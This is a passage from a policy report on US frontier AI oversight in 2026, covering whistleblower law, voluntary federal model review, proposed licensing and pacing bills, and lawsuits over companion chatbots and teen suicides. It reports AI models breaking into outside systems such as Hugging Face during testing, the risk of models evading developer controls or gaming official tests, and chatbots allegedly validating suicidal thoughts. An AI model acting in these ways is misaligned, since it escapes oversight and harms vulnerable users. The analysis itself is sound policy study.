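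The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety inside the company.

If California law governs their jobs, all three could well be covered employees, depending on their exact duties. But METR is a private organisation, so telling it about even a catastrophic danger is not a protected disclosure under SB 53. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for how Korbak communicated with METR, the act probably offers no remedy.

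The researchers would have a better claim if they had also warned a manager about such a danger or about a violation of SB 53. They would then need to show that the warning contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. Companies have legitimate reasons to control such information, such as protecting their model weights, so a court would need to see what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

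Outside evaluators depend on employees to answer their questions frankly, but SB 53 does not protect employees from retaliation for those answers. Legislators could extend the law's whistleblower protections to cover disclosures to outside evaluators. Developers would object that this lets staff pass secrets to private groups, but limiting the protection to disclosures made to evaluators who already have access to the company and are bound to confidentiality would address most of that objection.

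## Voluntary federal review before release

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the federal government mostly relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let security agencies test their models before release. In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal safety controls. Neither document contains a penalty. The government has still held back three models, using export controls for two and a request for the third.

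### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release publicly (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order's review process therefore focuses on hacking. It does not include tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

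The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access would let organisations such as power companies use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

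The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, and it sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. Press accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release. If the developer of Model A, the example from earlier sections, plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 August, the government's access could begin on 2 July, and the public might wait until September or later.

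The order has no compute threshold, so it might not cover Model A. If Model A were poor at hacking, California would still treat it as a frontier model, but the federal test would not cover it. The federal test is close to the capability-based definition that some critics of compute thresholds want, except that the federal definition is not public.

The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, although the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, had already signed agreements to evaluate models before and after release. It signed them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

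After testing, the order lets the government share its assessment with the developer, designate the model as covered and help choose the partners. It gives the government no power to delay or forbid a release. An earlier draft called for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes look compatible with keeping the benchmark secret, which matters because a developer that knew the test could train a model to do badly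 on it.

### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework that officials presented to a few companies on 4 August and decided not to publish, so outsiders know about it only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

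That last rule is unusual because it restricts internal use, while the state laws mainly require developers to describe it. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, back to early May. A review in the last 30 days before release would probably have come too late to prevent it.

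The framework excludes open-weight models, though officials told companies they were considering adding them, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. Including open models would not bring in the Chinese developers that worry Washington most. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

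Secrecy also weakens a scheme that depends on companies volunteering. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Smaller developers told Nolan's newsletter they worried that customers would come to prefer models with apparent government approval. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers.

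### Three models held back in June

The best-known government interventions came before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by placing them under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline days after unveiling them.

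Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer of the two, was still offline. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, told reporters that almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the action. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed. Amazon has an interest in Anthropic's success, but the government published no evidence that others could use to test its view.

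On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom officials had approved. It had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the administration's request. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The restriction lasted about 12 days, until the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default.

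### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed a second order and, with company executives, a separate accord. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*) and has little to do with safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control and a promise to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four layers involves giving the government a model to test.

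In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. It will coordinate the efforts of consumers, AI companies, the government, religious groups and others, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

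| Commitment in the accord | First step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes problems | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
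| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the other layers | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |
| Regular meetings between companies on standards and best practice | None announced | None |

Some rows are worded more softly than others. The companies "committed to having in place" the minimum standards but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company writes its own standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing.

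The accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, which makes the audit more ambitious in that respect than the Illinois compliance audit. It also starts a year earlier. But its findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish them.

### How voluntary the arrangement is

Under the June order, developers "would be able to" submit a model, with no consequences if they decline. The accord creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not have made review compulsory through this order, because it invokes no statute that would allow that.

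Section 3(c) of the order gives developers less protection than many readers assume. It states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. This only limits how officials may read section 3. It doesn't stop them from using other powers, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets the clause more broadly, as ruling out an approval agency, but notes that the same section creates the benchmark such an agency would need.

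This is why critics with very different politics describe the practice as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute uses similar language, as does the left-leaning Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created A De Facto Licensing System*. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the lack of rules, reasons and access to courts.

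The description is largely fair for June. Anthropic had no choice, and OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after seeing what had happened to its rival. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the description fits events since August, because the order does not require developers to announce that they have submitted a model, or the government to disclose what it asked for. TechTarget notes that government contractors may also feel they have to take part.

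The accord is voluntary, but state law could make parts of it enforceable. If a signatory copies its commitments into the safety framework that California requires, the state's Attorney General can sue it for ignoring them. A company can avoid this by leaving the commitments out of its framework.

### Whether promises without penalties hold

The administration argues that regulation would slow an industry the United States needs to lead, and that companies will cooperate if officials treat them as partners. The White House contrasts working "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it calls President Biden's top-down approach. Vice President JD Vance made the same case when the companies signed the accord, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

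Voluntary review has the advantage of speed. Officials finished the testing framework about two months after the order, while Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. Secret tests also let the NSA use what it knows about foreign hackers, which no state regulator could do. If the standards turn out to be wrong, the accord can be changed at the companies' next meeting.

Critics reply that a company keeps a promise only while doing so costs little. Most of the December deadlines are cheap to meet, because forming a team and hiring an auditor cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Keeping the promise would become expensive if an auditor found a control failing a week before a launch, with a competitor's model already on sale. The accord has no penalty for launching anyway.

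State fines are too small to change that calculation much, but the laws add publicity and the possibility of a lawsuit. Under the accord, the board might be the only body outside management to learn that the company had overruled its auditor.

The companies' record so far offers some support to both sides. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April without being ordered to. On 30 November it delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and chief executive Dario Amodei said it might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company competing with other developers. But Anthropic chose the delay itself, so it is not evidence that a developer would accept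 an unwelcome verdict from someone else.

OpenAI's record is worse. On the day its president signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed their models' break-ins, but Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate.

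The clearest examples of costly restraint thus come from one company, Anthropic, whose behavior is a poor basis for predicting how the other five will act. Basu calls its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slower development. Amodei described the accord as only "a start", and Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said instead that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

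## Proposed powers to approve, block or slow frontier models

No American statute specifically lets officials stop a developer from releasing a dangerous frontier model, so the Commerce Department had to use export controls when it wanted to hold back two Anthropic models in June 2026. Members of Congress and California legislators have since proposed much stronger laws, but none had passed by early December 2026.

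The proposals draw on four powers:

- binding safety standards, which a developer must meet whether or not anyone inspects the model first, much as American carmakers certify their own cars against federal rules;
- licensing, under which a developer may not release a model until a public authority approves it, as with new medicines;
- emergency orders, which stop a particular model that officials consider dangerous;
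- pacing limits, which restrict how fast capabilities grow, or how much computing power goes into improving them, even if no model has failed a test.

A government can have one of these powers without the others. For example, it could order a dangerous model off the market without requiring approval for every model.

Any federal bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump would have to sign any that passed. In September Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

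### What the bills would allow

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three of the federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. California legislators introduced two more bills on 7 December.

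| Proposal | Who evaluates | Main powers | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Emergency orders | Orders can cover it, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Licensing | Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, emergency orders, pacing limits | Testing comes before internal use |
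| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Compulsory testing | Testing comes before a model reaches the market |
| California AB 1 | Evaluators assigned by the state | Emergency orders | Developers must address severe risks before internal use |
| California SB 27 | Independent verifiers of computing reports | Pacing limits | Officials can delay or limit the use of models that automate AI research |

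Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan issued a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three Commerce bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

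According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". If there was no time for that, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

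No federal official could have restricted a frontier model on that ground in any other way. That would have made it harder for the government to repeat its June action against Anthropic, though it might have cited a different ground.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the Secretary could stop almost any model that poses a catastrophic risk, because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean that the harm itself is close.

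The July version also uses spending to determine which companies it covers. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The start-up from earlier sections, with $40 million in yearly sales, is not subject to the heavier duties in any of the three states. Under this test, it would be a large developer after two years of those sales if it had also spent the $1 billion.

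Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need an independent verification organisation. It would judge whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it could fail a company for having a weak plan, even if the company had followed it.

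Weighing a model's risks against its benefits would be very hard. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is ten lives a year, which the benefits of faster medical research might easily outweigh. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart, so honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions.

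Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argued that Congress had failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, and praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would still make a difference, because developers can normally challenge an agency's refusal in court, whereas OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 Sol.

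The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release. The draft would also make developers liable for some of what their models do. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises due process and describes the emergency power as narrow, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican sponsor.

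Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in 2025 and pressed Senate leaders for a vote in September 2026. Their bill would cover developers whose systems pass a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would attack the models as a hostile user might, partly in classified tests, and report on dangers such as loss of control. The security company ObjectSecurity notes that developers could not deploy a model without complying with the testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Complying seems to mean only taking the tests, so a developer could apparently release a model that did badly, which makes the bill closer to a testing requirement than to a licence.

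Other members of Congress have proposed narrower powers to stop a model. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies.

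California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, so companies could not choose lenient ones. Cal OES, which now only receives reports, could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want the evaluators stationed inside the companies.

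SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Cal OES could limit the amount used for frontier research and require a minimum share for risk mitigation.

If either bill passes in 2027, it will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

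### A model that fails a weapons test

Suppose the company with $2 billion in yearly revenue tests Model A in May 2027. Novices who use the model complete a fifth of the steps needed to make a known pathogen, twice the limit in the company's framework. The company raises its limit to a quarter, publishes a justification, and, as planned, starts using the model internally in June and releases it on 1 September. Today's state laws allow this as long as the company's statements are honest.

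If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill were in force, the Energy Department would test Model A before release and report the danger, but the company could apparently still release it in September. The company's staff could use the model from June.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company's revenue of $2 billion a year, or $6 billion over three years, would exceed the threshold for a very large developer, but it would qualify as one only if it had also spent $10 billion on AI. If it had, an independent verification organisation would examine its safeguards and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the company had spent less, it would have to report the risk itself. A provisional order issued on 1 June could last until 16 July, and a final order issued on 16 July could last until 14 October, so the September release would not happen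 unless the company first met the order's conditions.

The MONITOR Act would require the company to get approval before releasing Model A. Officials would not need to show that a disaster was close. But the requirement applies to release, so staff might keep using the model while the company waited.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally. If the federal standard were a tenth of the steps, rewriting the company's own limit would not solve its problem. AB 1 would have a similar effect in California, where Cal OES could suspend the model's use in June and its release in September. SB 27 would matter only if the company were using Model A to automate its research or devoting too little computing power to risk mitigation.

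Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Model A might qualify because its test involved a pathogen, but the government apparently could not block it if the test had involved nerve gas instead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

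Even testing a model before internal use can come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them, before anyone had decided whether they were safe to use. To prevent a similar break-in, a regulator would need standards for the test environment or the power to halt a model during development. Both AB 1 and the July FRONTIER Act include the power to halt.

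### Arguments about licensing

Critics of licensing doubt that anyone can test models well enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the most important requirements in a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Suppose, for example, that developers submit 100 models, ten of them dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block eight dangerous models and nine safe ones. It would also approve two dangerous models, which customers might trust more because of the approval.

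Supporters can reply that the alternative is to release all ten. Regulators approve medicines on imperfect evidence too, and they can attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the product. This reply is strong if a bad release does far more harm than delaying a safe one, as supporters believe about catastrophic risk. It is weaker if developers can train models to recognise and pass the official test, because the 80% could then fall towards zero without the regulator noticing.

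The federal government also has few people to do the work. CAISI, which the administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would reduce the need for skilled public employees, who are in short supply, by relying on private evaluators, though officials would still have to supervise them. The SAFE AI Act would need many more skilled public employees. Developers' fees could pay for them, just as drug companies' fees pay for much of the review of new medicines, but the government would still compete with AI companies for the same people.

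An agency's independence may be harder to secure than its funding. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. A president who controls approvals could favour friendly companies or punish critics. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July Act would have given most of its new powers to an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints without Senate confirmation. The Act's hearings, court review and reports to Congress would have provided some protection. The danger is greater with licensing than with emergency orders, because an official can hurt a company just by delaying a decision.

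Approval delays can cause harm even when nobody has bad motives. A developer that releases a model every three months cannot easily wait two months for each approval, and a hospital or a software company loses the use of a better model in the meantime. Evaluators who work inside the company could shorten the wait by testing during training, and Congress could set a deadline for decisions. The regulator would also have to say which updates need a new licence. A developer might postpone a security fix if every small change needed one, but it could add a dangerous ability after approval if few changes did.

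Opponents often warn that licensing protects large companies from competition. At the frontier, delay is a better argument for this than the cost of paperwork. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours on the European Commission's assumptions, or $112 million at $2 an hour, so a $1 million review would add less than 1%. But a large company can keep selling its older products while it waits for approval, while a start-up with one model and no other income may run out of money. A legal deadline for the regulator would help small developers more than an exemption from testing, which would leave their models as dangerous as before.

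The most politically powerful objection concerns competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump cited President Xi's promise not to stand in AI's way. An American licensing requirement would not stop a Chinese company from developing a model, or an American from downloading one whose weights are public. Supporters reply that an American model can hurt Americans whatever China does, and that blocking one dangerous model for 90 days would not decide a national competition. That reply works for emergency orders but is weaker for licensing, which delays every covered model, and weakest for pacing limits, which are meant to slow the leading companies.

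Some advocates focus less on licences than on who writes the rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding standards set by government, "not AI companies", and for independent tests before both internal and external use (ARI, 2026). Such standards could remove the incentive for developers to write vague frameworks, without making them all wait for permission. Like licensing, they would still depend on reliable tests.

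### Pacing and recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Legislators took up the subject in the second half of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that developers could lose control of their agents, and in September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both California bills, told followers that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, while stressing how uncertain this was.

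Laws that deal with one model at a time are poorly suited to this process. If a company takes six months to build each model and evaluators take two months to test it, the evaluators finish well before the next model is ready. If AI researchers cut the build time to one month, the company will have a second model before the evaluators have finished testing the first, and a third soon after. The company may also use all of these models only for its own research, in which case a law that applies only at release would never cover them.

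The SAFE AI Act is the first federal proposal to address this directly. The act would let CAISI require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

SB 27 addresses the problem through computing power, which is easier to count. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 65,000 for research, 33,000 for customers and 2,000 for risk mitigation. If Cal OES set a minimum share of 10% for risk mitigation, the developer would have to move 8,000 more chips to it. It would have a strong incentive to relabel some research as risk mitigation instead. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so the independent verifiers would have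 to decide how much of that training counts as risk mitigation.

A limit on research computing would also weaken over time. Progress depends roughly on the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently researchers use them. If efficiency doubled every six months, a company held to 65,000 research chips could do as much after a year as 260,000 chips could at the start. Automated research might speed up the doubling. Cal OES could respond by lowering the limit or by delaying the internal use of models that automate research, which the bill would also allow.

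KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers described their package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The powers Newsweek lists for SB 27 are more flexible, since officials could choose whether to impose a limit and how strict to make it.

Hashim and colleagues consider the start date the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on 1 April 2027, CAISI would not get its pacing powers until October 2028, which could be more than a year after the event Woodside worries about. However, a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for its main rules and a year before developers had to publish frameworks. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost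 immediately.

Emergency powers are a poor substitute for pacing limits because the Secretary would have to find that a particular model was dangerous, and a company could improve its models very quickly without any one of them meeting that test. Congress could shorten the gap by requiring developers to start reporting immediately the share of their research that AI systems do on their own, and imposing the limits later. Reporting needs far fewer officials than testing.

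### Limits proposed by developers

Some developers now ask for limits. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in December that in 2027 governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law". A Microsoft paper proposes legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, and safeguards that become stricter as AI research becomes more autonomous.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers themselves agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such an agreement could begin sooner than a statute. But each company would have a reason to leave as soon as it suspected a rival of cheating, and an agreement between competitors to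 hold back products may violate antitrust law.

To enforce such a limit, someone has to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Evaluators can calculate the number cheaply, and it has tended to fall as developers train larger models on more text.

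Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

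Regulators could instead test models on the tasks themselves, for example by measuring how much of an AI research project a model can finish without help. Such tests come closer to measuring what legislators fear, but they are expensive, developers can train for them, and evaluators need new ones whenever models master the old ones. A regulator could use several measures and apply the limit when any one passed a set level. This would make the limit harder to game, but it would also stop some models because of a single misleading score.

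## The deaths, lawsuits and studies behind companion chatbot laws

Supporters of companion chatbot laws argue that many people, including many minors, confide in chatbots, that some designs make users dependent, and that dependence, or a bad answer at the wrong moment, can do serious harm. They also argue that legislators can make companies change the design. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths brought the risk of serious harm to legislators' attention, although neither of the two best-known suits has produced a finding about what caused a death.

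### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. She also sued its founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the app. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, her complaint alleges that the app presented itself to Setzer as a real person and a lover, and that his mental health declined severely soon after he began using it. Character Technologies said it had measures to prevent conversations about self-harm.

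The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed on 21 May 2025, but she did not find that Character.AI had harmed anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that she dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

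Her ruling on product liability matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Courts have usually applied this rule to physical goods, not to the ideas in a book or film. Conway treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

Much of what worries parents falls between clear cases of design, such as a missing age check, and clear cases of expression, such as a character's opinion about death. A character's declaration of love is expression, but the company may have designed the character to make it because affection keeps users talking.

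Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company said courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over suicides. Conway replied that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

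Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the suit, reads the decision as a ruling that chatbot outputs are not protected speech, but the judge left that question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. The critics have a point, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and users read a chatbot's output as language. But a court could accept that the output is speech and still allow a claim about a missing age check.

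No higher court reviewed the ruling, so *Garcia* is one trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts may follow or ignore. The defendants had no automatic right to appeal at that point, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

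It had more influence on legislators. Megan Garcia campaigned for California's SB 243. In September 2025, she told a Senate committee about design features such as a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

### Raine and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their lawyers, Edelson (2026).

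OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

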